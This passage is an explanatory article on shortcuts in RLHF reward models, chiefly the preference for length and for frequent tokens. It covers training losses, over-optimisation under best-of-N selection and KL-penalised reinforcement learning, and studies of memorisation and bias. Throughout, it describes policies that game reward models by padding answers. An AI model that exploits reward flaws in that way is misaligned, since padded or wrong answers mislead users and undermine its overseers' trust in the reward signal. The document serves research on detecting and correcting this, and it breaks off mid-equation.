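# Length and token-frequency shortcuts in reward models, and whether rationale losses remove them

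## What is a reward model, and what is a shortcut in one?

A reward model scores or compares responses to a prompt, and developers train it to predict which response people will prefer. Most people can choose between two answers even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step, the language model is usually called the policy. The policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, and a response can score highly for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

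### Preference data

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Much later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect model of one contractor would often disagree with another.

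Preference pairs can also be collected in other ways. Some interfaces ask how much better one response is than the other, though developers usually keep only which one won. LitBench, a dataset of short stories, infers its pairs from Reddit votes. Many teams use a language model instead of people to choose. Lambert points out that, whatever the source, the chosen response need not be correct, only judged better than the alternative. He also lists human biases that affect the data, including preferences for flattery, long answers and certain kinds of formatting.

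A preference pair records which of two answers a labeller chose, but not why. If the labeller chose the longer answer because it covered an exception that the shorter one missed, the dataset doesn't include that reason. Rationale losses are meant to supply this missing information by training the reward model on stated reasons as well as choices.

### The scalar reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

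Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. This new layer, called the "head", usually takes as input the model's internal state at the last token of the response. Its output is $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the reward model's weights.

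The number has no meaning until something ties it to the preferences. The standard tie is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge picks the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$ to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

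$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, the difference is −1, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give 0.31 again, because only the difference enters. (For this reason OpenAI's team shifted its reward model's scores before reinforcement learning, so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.)

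Any feature of the two texts that helps raise $r_\theta(x, y_c)$ relative to $r_\theta(x, y_r)$ therefore lowers the loss, whether it is the answer's accuracy or its word count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the comparisons do not fully determine the scores outside the range of the data. Many scoring rules fit the same pairs but can give very different scores to responses unlike any in the training set.

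Scalar models are still the normal choice. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls them the standard reward interface in RLHF, though it proposes an alternative. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing scalar model and subtracts a penalty from the scores of over-long responses, which suggests that its developers did not trust the raw score on length.

### Generative reward models

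A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It takes a text containing instructions, the prompt and both responses, and writes a judgement that ends in a verdict. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest version of the training loss, $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$. Here $s$ is the input text, $l$ is the correct label (A or B), $w$ is the token the model writes as its verdict, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that a model with weights $\phi$ assigns to that token.

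Most current versions reason before they decide. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Developers can also add requests to the prompt. A widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model not to let the length of the responses influence it, but whether the model complies has to be tested.

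Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so the reward model's verdict has to be converted into a number. The common method is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the winning label as the reward. Wang and colleagues found that this probability often collapses when the model reasons before deciding, and becomes a poor measure of how much better one response is. Instead, they have the policy write several responses to one prompt and the reward model compare them with each other. Each response earns a reward in proportion to the number of others it beats.

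The evidence is mixed on whether written judgements make a reward model more reliable. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, which lowered the risk of exploitation. However, Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

### Shortcuts, and three kinds of length

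The word "shortcut" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

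A shortcut in a reward model is a cue that predicts the preference labels in the training data but is not the quality the labels are meant to measure. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, formalize this by dividing the features a model can extract from a response into those that carry the desired traits and those that are spurious. The true reward depends only on the desired traits. A model that relies on spurious features ranks pairs well when those features correlate with the labels, and much worse when they don't.

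Length doesn't fit this definition neatly, because a longer answer is often a better one. Four answers to the prompt "How many days does February have?" illustrate the difficulty.

| | Answer | Words | Effect of the extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It has 28 days. | 4 | (starting point) |
| B | It has 28 days, or 29 in a leap year. | 10 | Adds useful content to A |
| C | Great question! February is the second month of the year, and many people wonder about its length. It has 28 days, or 29 in a leap year. I hope this helps! | 31 | Adds nothing to B |
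| D | It has 28 days, or 29 in a leap year. Leap years come every four years without exception, so 2100 will be one. | 23 | Does harm to B, since 2100 will not be a leap year |

B is the short correct answer and C is the padded one. A good reward model should score B above A, and a correction that stopped it from doing so would make the model worse. It should score D below B, and C no higher than B, perhaps a little lower because the padding wastes the reader's time. So a reward model that gives long answers high scores is not necessarily using a shortcut. The quantity to measure is reliance, meaning how much the reward changes when a cue changes and everything else of value stays the same. Comparing B with C nearly isolates reliance on length, but C also has a compliment and a friendly sign-off, which could change the score on their own.

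Growth in response length during training is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that length rose quickly, but mostly in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never received as input. A preference for long text in the reward model therefore could not have directly caused that part of the growth. The length adjustment added in that work compared each response only with others to the same prompt, to avoid penalizing answers to questions that need long ones.

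### Two ways of putting pressure on a reward model

Developers search for text that the reward model scores highly, and this search tends to find text whose score is mistakenly high. Small errors in the scores might do little damage if people only used them to grade finished text.

The simplest search is best-of-N selection. The language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward, $y^* = \arg\max_y r_\theta(x, y)$ in the notation of *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Suppose a reward model's score is true quality (1 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D) plus 0.05 per word. The responses then score 1.20, 2.50, 3.55 and 2.15. This model correctly ranks B above both A and D, but best-of-four selection returns C, the padded answer. At 0.10 per word, the false answer D also overtakes B, by 3.3 to 3.0. Drawing more samples does not help, since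 a larger batch is more likely to contain a response that is even longer than C and has less content.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. To keep the policy from wandering off into text that merely fools the reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

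Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r_\theta(x, y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the February example with 0.05 per word, C outscores B by 1.05, so the odds of C against B grow by a factor of $\exp(1.05/\beta)$, which is about 2.9 at $\beta = 1$, 8.2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 36,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how far the policy moves towards padding, but it is the same for a given amount of drift whether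 or not that drift improves the answers.

Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimisation. They usually study it by training against a small proxy reward model and using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found it with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. There, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, with no measurable gain in the gold score. Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and again describe an amount of drift beyond which true performance can level off or fall.

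### Length, token frequency and held-out accuracy

Length is the most studied shortcut, according to Ye and colleagues. Token frequency is much less familiar. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the models overvalue more frequent tokens.

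Token frequency here means how common a token is in ordinary text, not how often it appears in preferred responses. A word like "certainly" might be fairly rare in ordinary text but common in a dataset's chosen responses. A reward model that scored it higher for that reason would be following the labels, not the word's overall frequency. Whether token frequency is a shortcut in the strict sense depends on whether common tokens predict the labels, which we can't determine from scores for single tokens.

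The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which developers set aside from the same dataset before training. This check cannot expose either shortcut, because a random split leaves the same regularities in both sets. If the longer response is the chosen one in 70% of a dataset's pairs, the rule "pick the longer" will score about 70% on both the training and the held-out pairs. If labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, that score would look respectable for a reward model. The rule would also reflect a real pattern in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues that do predict the chosen response in their training data. In Geirhos and colleagues' example of telling stars from moons, a rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) all pass a test drawn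 from the same source. Only a test in which the cue and the quality do not go together, as in answers B and C, can distinguish such rules.

Held-out accuracy can also mislead about the policy that a reward model will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of generative reward model on creative writing: those that reason before giving a verdict and those that give only the verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. Yet policies trained against the verdict-only models reached a higher peak rating from a separate gold model in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained against a reasoning model rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of reward model also differed in their training method, and the gold model is a learned judge too, so the experiment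 does not show that either reasoning or a shortcut caused the lower ratings.

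## How does training on comparisons teach a preference for length?

Suppose a dataset contains 100 preference pairs, and in 62 of them the labeller chose the longer response. Now take about the simplest reward model that could learn anything from these pairs. Its only input is which response is longer, and its only adjustable number is $b$, the score advantage it gives to the longer one. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

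$$L(b) = -0.62\,\log\sigma(b) - 0.38\,\log\sigma(-b).$$

At $b = 0$, the model gives both responses the same score, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The loss is lowest, at about 0.664, when $\sigma(b) = 0.62$, which means $b = \log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.49. The model can therefore lower its loss without any information about what either response says.

Although the drop is only 0.029, the model scores the longer response higher in all 100 pairs, including the 38 in which the labellers chose the shorter one. Its predicted probability is accurate, since the longer response does win 62% of the time, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning use the scores rather than the probabilities.

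### Why training finds the cue early and keeps it

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope of the loss is $\sigma(b) - 0.62$, which is −0.12 at the start, so the first step raises $b$. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs with the same kind of logistic loss but without a separate reward model. Near the starting point, the gradient is proportional to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Any feature whose average difference isn't zero therefore gains weight from the first step.

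That is true of accuracy as well as length, but a network needs far more complex computation to tell whether an answer is accurate than to tell whether it is long. According to *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), researchers often attribute shortcut learning to the simplicity of the cue, combined with the fact that large models tend to learn simpler patterns.

Once the model has learned the length rule, pairs that fit the rule affect training less than the exceptions do. The gradient from each pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. At $b = 0$ that factor is 0.5 for every pair. At $b = 0.49$ it is 0.38 for the 62 pairs that fit the rule and 0.62 for the 38 exceptions. The two groups' gradients on $b$ then cancel ($62 \times 0.38 = 38 \times 0.62$), so $b$ stops changing. The smaller factor also reduces what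 the model learns about other features from the 62 pairs. If the labeller chose the longer answer in one of them because it was more accurate, the model now learns less about accuracy from that pair than it would have at the start.

More pairs of the same kind don't weaken the learned preference. An estimate of $b$ has a standard error of about 0.21 from 100 pairs and about 0.02 from 10,000, but both estimates centre on 0.49. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's error in later use into an estimation error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and a shift error, which comes from differences between the training pairs and the later ones and doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The companion post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* reports a test on a small neural network in which accuracy on pairs with a reversed cue was about 25% after training on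 either 2,000 or 128,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The shift error appears only when the relation between cue and quality changes. Until then the cue may be useful, since *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that spurious correlations can improve performance on data like the training data. Optimising a policy against the reward model can break the relation, because the policy can add words without improving the response.

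### Average bias and correlation with quality

The one-number model had no access to content. A real reward model does, so would it still put weight on length? Moya and colleagues treat this case by dividing the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its true value, and spurious ones, which don't. For each pair they take the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. When score differences are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and the best weights $w$ satisfy

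$$\Sigma\, w = 2\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the feature differences, and the matrix $\Sigma$ contains the averages of their products. In the theorem, weight on a spurious feature has two sources. The first, mean spurious bias, occurs when chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The second, correlation leakage, occurs when differences in the feature correlate with differences in real quality. If either is present, the weight on the feature is "generically" non-zero, meaning it is zero only for special values.

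The special values deserve a look. Take one quality feature and one length feature, scaled so that the average squared difference is 1. The weight on length is then

$$w_L = \frac{2(\mu_L - \rho\,\mu_Q)}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_Q$ are the average differences in length and quality, and $\rho$ is the average product of the two. To put numbers in, record each difference as +1 if the chosen response has more of the feature and −1 if it has less. Longer responses win 62 of 100 pairs, so $\mu_L = 0.24$. Let the better response win 80 of 100, so $\mu_Q = 0.60$. The only thing left to vary is how often the better response is also the longer one.

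| Better response is also the longer one | Wins for the longer response if labellers judged only quality | Actual wins for the longer response | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 62% | +0.48 |
| 60% of pairs | 56% | 62% | +0.25 |
| 70% of pairs | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 80% of pairs | 68% | 62% | −0.38 |

The same 62% can lead to a preference for length, no preference, or a penalty. Length gains weight when labellers choose the longer response more often than its quality explains. If they judge only quality and the model measures quality perfectly, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. In this small case, a positive correlation with no average bias ($\mu_L = 0$) would give length a negative weight. Moya and colleagues' description of leakage, as weight meant for causal features spilling over into spurious ones, suggests instead that it should make a model favour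 length.

The zero weight on length depends on the model measuring quality perfectly. Suppose instead that its quality feature points to the wrong response in one pair out of five, at random. In the 70% row, $\mu_Q$ then falls to 0.36 and $\rho$ to 0.24, and the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.33, although the labellers are no more biased towards length than before. Length is useful here because it carries information about quality that the quality feature misses. With no quality feature, the weight returns to about 0.49. Real reward models are somewhere in between, and the worse they are at judging content, the more they gain from length.

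Moya and colleagues showed the effect in a language model by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on attributes such as price, distance and rating. Other attributes, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on value but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data. The trained model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than one would expect between length and quality, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen with real preference data. The researchers defend the artificial design by arguing that the two kinds of attribute are hard to separate in real data.

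*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), stresses that both sources of weight depend only on the distribution the pairs come from. Both papers therefore change the mixture of pairs instead of collecting more. They add "ties", which are pairs of equally good responses with randomly assigned winners.

### Different rewards can fit the same comparisons

Comparisons never fully determine a reward, because many scoring rules can fit the same pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) adds that a larger sample doesn't remove this ambiguity, and that it can make a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one.

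Suppose the training data contain only two answers about February, A ("It has 28 days.") and B, which adds the leap year, with B chosen. One reward model, a fact counter, gives a point for each correct fact and subtracts one for each false statement, so A gets 1 and B gets 2. Another, a word counter, gives one point for every six words, so A gets 0.67 and B gets 1.67. Both models score B exactly 1 point above A, so both have a loss of 0.31. Adding more pairs in which the chosen answer has six more words for each extra correct fact would leave their losses equal. But the fact counter gives the padded answer C the same score as B, while the word counter scores C 3.5 points higher than B. The word counter also scores the false answer D about 2.2 points above B.

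The data can also fail to teach a reward model that the prompt matters. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that there are vastly more possible responses than training pairs, so a given pair of responses usually occurs only once, with one prompt. A model can therefore widen the gap between the two responses' scores, and so lower the loss, even if its scores don't depend on the prompt. To test this, Mao and colleagues recomputed the score gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, after replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so the responses alone largely determined which one the model preferred, even when neither was related to the prompt.

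### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues turn this observation into a measurement by splitting the reward into a sum:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y).$$

The prompt-free reward $r_2$ depends only on the response. The prompt-related reward $r_1$ is the rest. Many splits would satisfy this equation, so the authors add a condition: averaged over prompts, the prompt-related part should favour neither response. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, they look for the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ at which

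$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r_\theta(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have led to both responses. It falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search finds the answer, with no need to train a second model.

Suppose answers A and B could have come from only two equally likely prompts: "How many days does February have?" and the same question with "Answer in four words" added. A reward model scores B 3 points above A for the plain question and 1 point above A for the restricted one, although B breaks the restriction. The prompt-free gap is the average of the two, 2 points, which leaves a prompt-related gap of +1 for the plain question and −1 for the restricted one. The instruction did shift the scores toward A, but the larger prompt-free gap kept B ahead.

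Mao and colleagues then built two training sets from SHP, an open preference dataset, so that they knew what the prompt-free part should contain. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one set, the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew rapidly for these pairs and fell for the other 20%, as it would if the model were learning to prefer longer responses. When the researchers instead trained first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, more of the pairs with a shorter chosen response came earlier in training. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

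For the other set, they took half of the SHP pairs and added a reversed copy of each, in which the originally rejected response was the winner. The copy's prompt ended with a request for the shortest possible answer if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and for the longest possible answer if it was the shorter one. A model that used the prompt could fit both the originals and the copies. Under ordinary training, however, the prompt-free reward came to strongly favour the originally rejected responses, and RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%. Training on the original pairs alone gave 52.0%, and the reordered training gave 51.6% with the reversed copies included.

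All these benchmark scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the gaps during training are better evidence than the final accuracies. The reordering improved accuracy more with larger models and ordinary data. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 300,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%.

A large prompt-free reward doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, though. Answer D contains a false statement about leap years, so a good reward model should give it a lower score whatever the prompt. A small prompt-free reward doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since a model might score longer answers higher only for certain kinds of question. Mao and colleagues also note that a real model's reward need not be the sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, so the calculated parts may be inaccurate. For that reason, they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score.

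### What reward models memorise

A flexible model can also keep the length rule and memorise the 38 exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this by comparing the average probability of the correct choice in a pair between reward models that had trained on the pair and reward models that hadn't. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. If models give the correct choice an average probability of 0.9 after training on a pair and 0.3 otherwise, the pair's memorisation is 0.6.

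The researchers used two datasets of conversations between people and language models. PRISM (the dataset, not the method for training reward models with the same name) has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 models. COMMUNITY has about 137,000, with all responses from one model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept each user's conversations together so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another. They then described the responses with 84 features and fitted a separate model to predict which pairs the reward models got right, using the differences in these features and the dataset's metadata.

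Length was grouped with features for complexity and variety of wording. The group's average contribution to the predictions was larger for unseen pairs than for seen ones, at 0.36 against 0.15 in PRISM and 0.20 against 0.10 in COMMUNITY. Memorisation was low when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, and high when it was shorter or simpler. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs tended to have short chosen responses, some of them a single word. The reward models apparently learned a general rule in favour of longer responses and memorised individual exceptions, so they had only the rule to apply to new pairs.

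The researchers also found that the models memorised features of how each dataset was made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. In COMMUNITY, whether users came from a later round of recruitment mattered. The pairs that benefited most from training were those in which people had a clear favourite, although one might expect memorisation to help mainly with close calls. The PRISM models were trained with a loss that encouraged wider score gaps on such pairs, which could explain the result there, but the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term.

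Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models fall back on length outside their training distribution. Their unseen pairs came from new users in the same dataset, so the claim about more distant data is an extrapolation, though a natural one. They also trained for three passes over the data to bring out memorisation, but accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one, so the effect may be weaker in a normally trained model. The analysis is correlational, since they did not change a response's length and measure the effect on its score. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

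### The 2023 length study

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) made length a standard concern. Earlier work had noticed that responses grew longer during RLHF but mostly treated this as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced it mainly to the reward model in the 2023 paper. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, for which a language model wrote better and worse responses as instructed.

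| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlation is an average over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost the entire gain came from moving to longer bands.

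They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Judges simulated with OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. On Stack the figures were 59% and 58%, and on RLCD 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the easiest way for the policy to write longer responses was to be more descriptive.

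### The labellers' part and the model's part

Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, and this preference is partly justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, only WebGPT had hired labellers, and it had the weakest tendency for longer answers to win, less than six percentage points above an even split. RLCD, which had no human labellers, had the strongest. Its winning answers tend to be longer because of how a language model writes when asked for a helpful response.

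The model then strengthens this tendency, though the correlations in the table exaggerate by how much. If the longer response wins 55.7% of pairs, the correlation between being longer and being chosen is only about 0.11, while the correlation between length and reward is 0.72. The gap is partly due to noise in the labels, which the scores don't have. The one-number model at the start of this section would fit the 62% exactly as the loss requires, and its scores would still correlate perfectly with which response is longer. Length may also correlate with reward because the longer responses really are better.

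Singhal and colleagues got better evidence by balancing the data, discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned little apart from length. On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 but accuracy stayed at 61.9%, which shows that a reward model can learn something else from such data. On RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62, even though longer responses no longer won more often in the training data. Either the model relied on features that go along with length, or longer responses deserved their scores, and these figures don't show which.

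The researchers also tracked the models' scores on individual training pairs. For most pairs, the final gap between the two scores was near zero, so the models had learned almost nothing about them. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer response, and in the great majority of their confident errors, the shorter response was labelled as better. A slight preference for length among labellers doesn't explain this pattern on its own. It is consistent with models learning length easily and most other reasons for a preference with difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the association persists in later reward models, with rank correlations between length and reward of about 0.27 to 0.47.

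## Do reward models favour frequent tokens?

Reward models seem to favour common words when they score one-word answers, but there is little evidence that they do so in full-length responses. Token frequency is therefore a less well established shortcut than length, which Singhal and colleagues traced from the training pairs through the reward model to the policy's output. The question is hard to settle partly because "favouring frequent tokens" can mean three different things. A stiff version of answer A from the February example, "It comprises 28 days," helps show the difference.

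| Claim about reward models | Change that would raise the score |
|---|---|
| They favour tokens that are common in ordinary text | It **has** 28 days. |
| They favour tokens that are common in preferred responses | **Certainly!** It comprises 28 days. |
| They favour repeated tokens | It comprises 28 days, **28 days, 28 days**. |

"Has" and "comprises" mean the same thing here, but "has" is far more common in English. Adding "Certainly!" or repeating "28 days" also lengthens the answer, so a higher score might only reflect a preference for length.

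### Scoring every token as an answer

The best evidence on ordinary word frequency comes from Christian and colleagues, who tested ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The Llama vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma vocabulary about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. The researchers scored every token as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

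For the frequency test, they fitted a linear regression of reward on the logarithm of word frequency, using counts based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. They then added each word's sentiment (how positive or negative it is) as a second predictor, because positive words tend to be more common. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

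| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment should distort the uncontrolled results for the "best" and "worst" prompts in opposite directions. Positive words score well as answers to "best", which makes the effect of frequency look larger than it is, and badly as answers to "worst", which makes it look smaller. If the true frequency slope were 0.2 for both prompts and sentiment shifted it by 0.1, the uncontrolled slopes would be 0.3 for "best" and 0.1 for "worst". Controlling for sentiment would return both to 0.2.

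The counts did move in these directions, but they ended far apart, at 2 and 8. A fixed bonus for common words under every prompt doesn't explain this difference well. The gap between "best" and "greatest" is also odd, since the models' scores for the two prompts were highly correlated. Many of the slopes may be close to the threshold for significance. The control might also have reduced the sample, if only words with a sentiment rating could enter the regression.

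The paper plots the sizes of the slopes but doesn't state them, and even a very small effect can be statistically significant in a large sample. With 5,000 words, a correlation of about 0.03 would be significant, although frequency would then explain less than 0.1% of the variation in reward.

The top-scoring answers suggest the preference for frequent tokens is not overwhelming. One Gemma-based model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, above "hope". Language models given the same question often assigned their highest probabilities to words like "The" and "A", but neither appears among the top 20 answers of any of the ten reward models.

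### From one word to a long response

One-word answers remove differences in length, grammar and word order, and they let researchers test every possible answer instead of a sample. But a common word may also be a better answer, and controlling for sentiment doesn't account for that. "Love" is both common and a sensible reply to the question, while many rare words are technical terms that would be poor replies to any of the three prompts.

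The test also covers a limited range of words. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, mostly reserve single tokens for common strings, so a very rare word usually takes several tokens and is excluded.

The larger problem is that developers train reward models mostly on full responses, so the training comparisons barely constrain how a model scores a lone word. The score of a long response also isn't a sum of scores for its words, because the reward head usually computes it from the model's internal state at the last token. A model that gives a bonus to "has" as a complete answer therefore may not give one to the same word in a 300-word explanation.

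Christian and colleagues looked at longer answers using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common in them. The researchers didn't test word frequency in these strings.

### Leakage from pretraining

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models favour common words because of leakage from the base model. This is the language model that a reward model is built from, and it has already learned how likely each token is.

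In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that reward models can inherit preferences in this way. They compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". When prompts asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The Llama and Gemma base models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

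The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps and stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Some existing reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

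These results make leakage plausible, but they are not evidence that word frequency leaks. They measure differences between base models, and a word that is common in Llama's training text is usually common in Gemma's too. A bonus for common words would therefore raise scores in both groups and largely cancel out of the comparison. A more direct test would track the frequency slope during reward training.

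If leakage does occur in full responses, the KL penalty could amplify it. Suppose a reward consists of true quality $q$ plus a leaked term, $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy's starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the leak. The best policy under the usual objective is then

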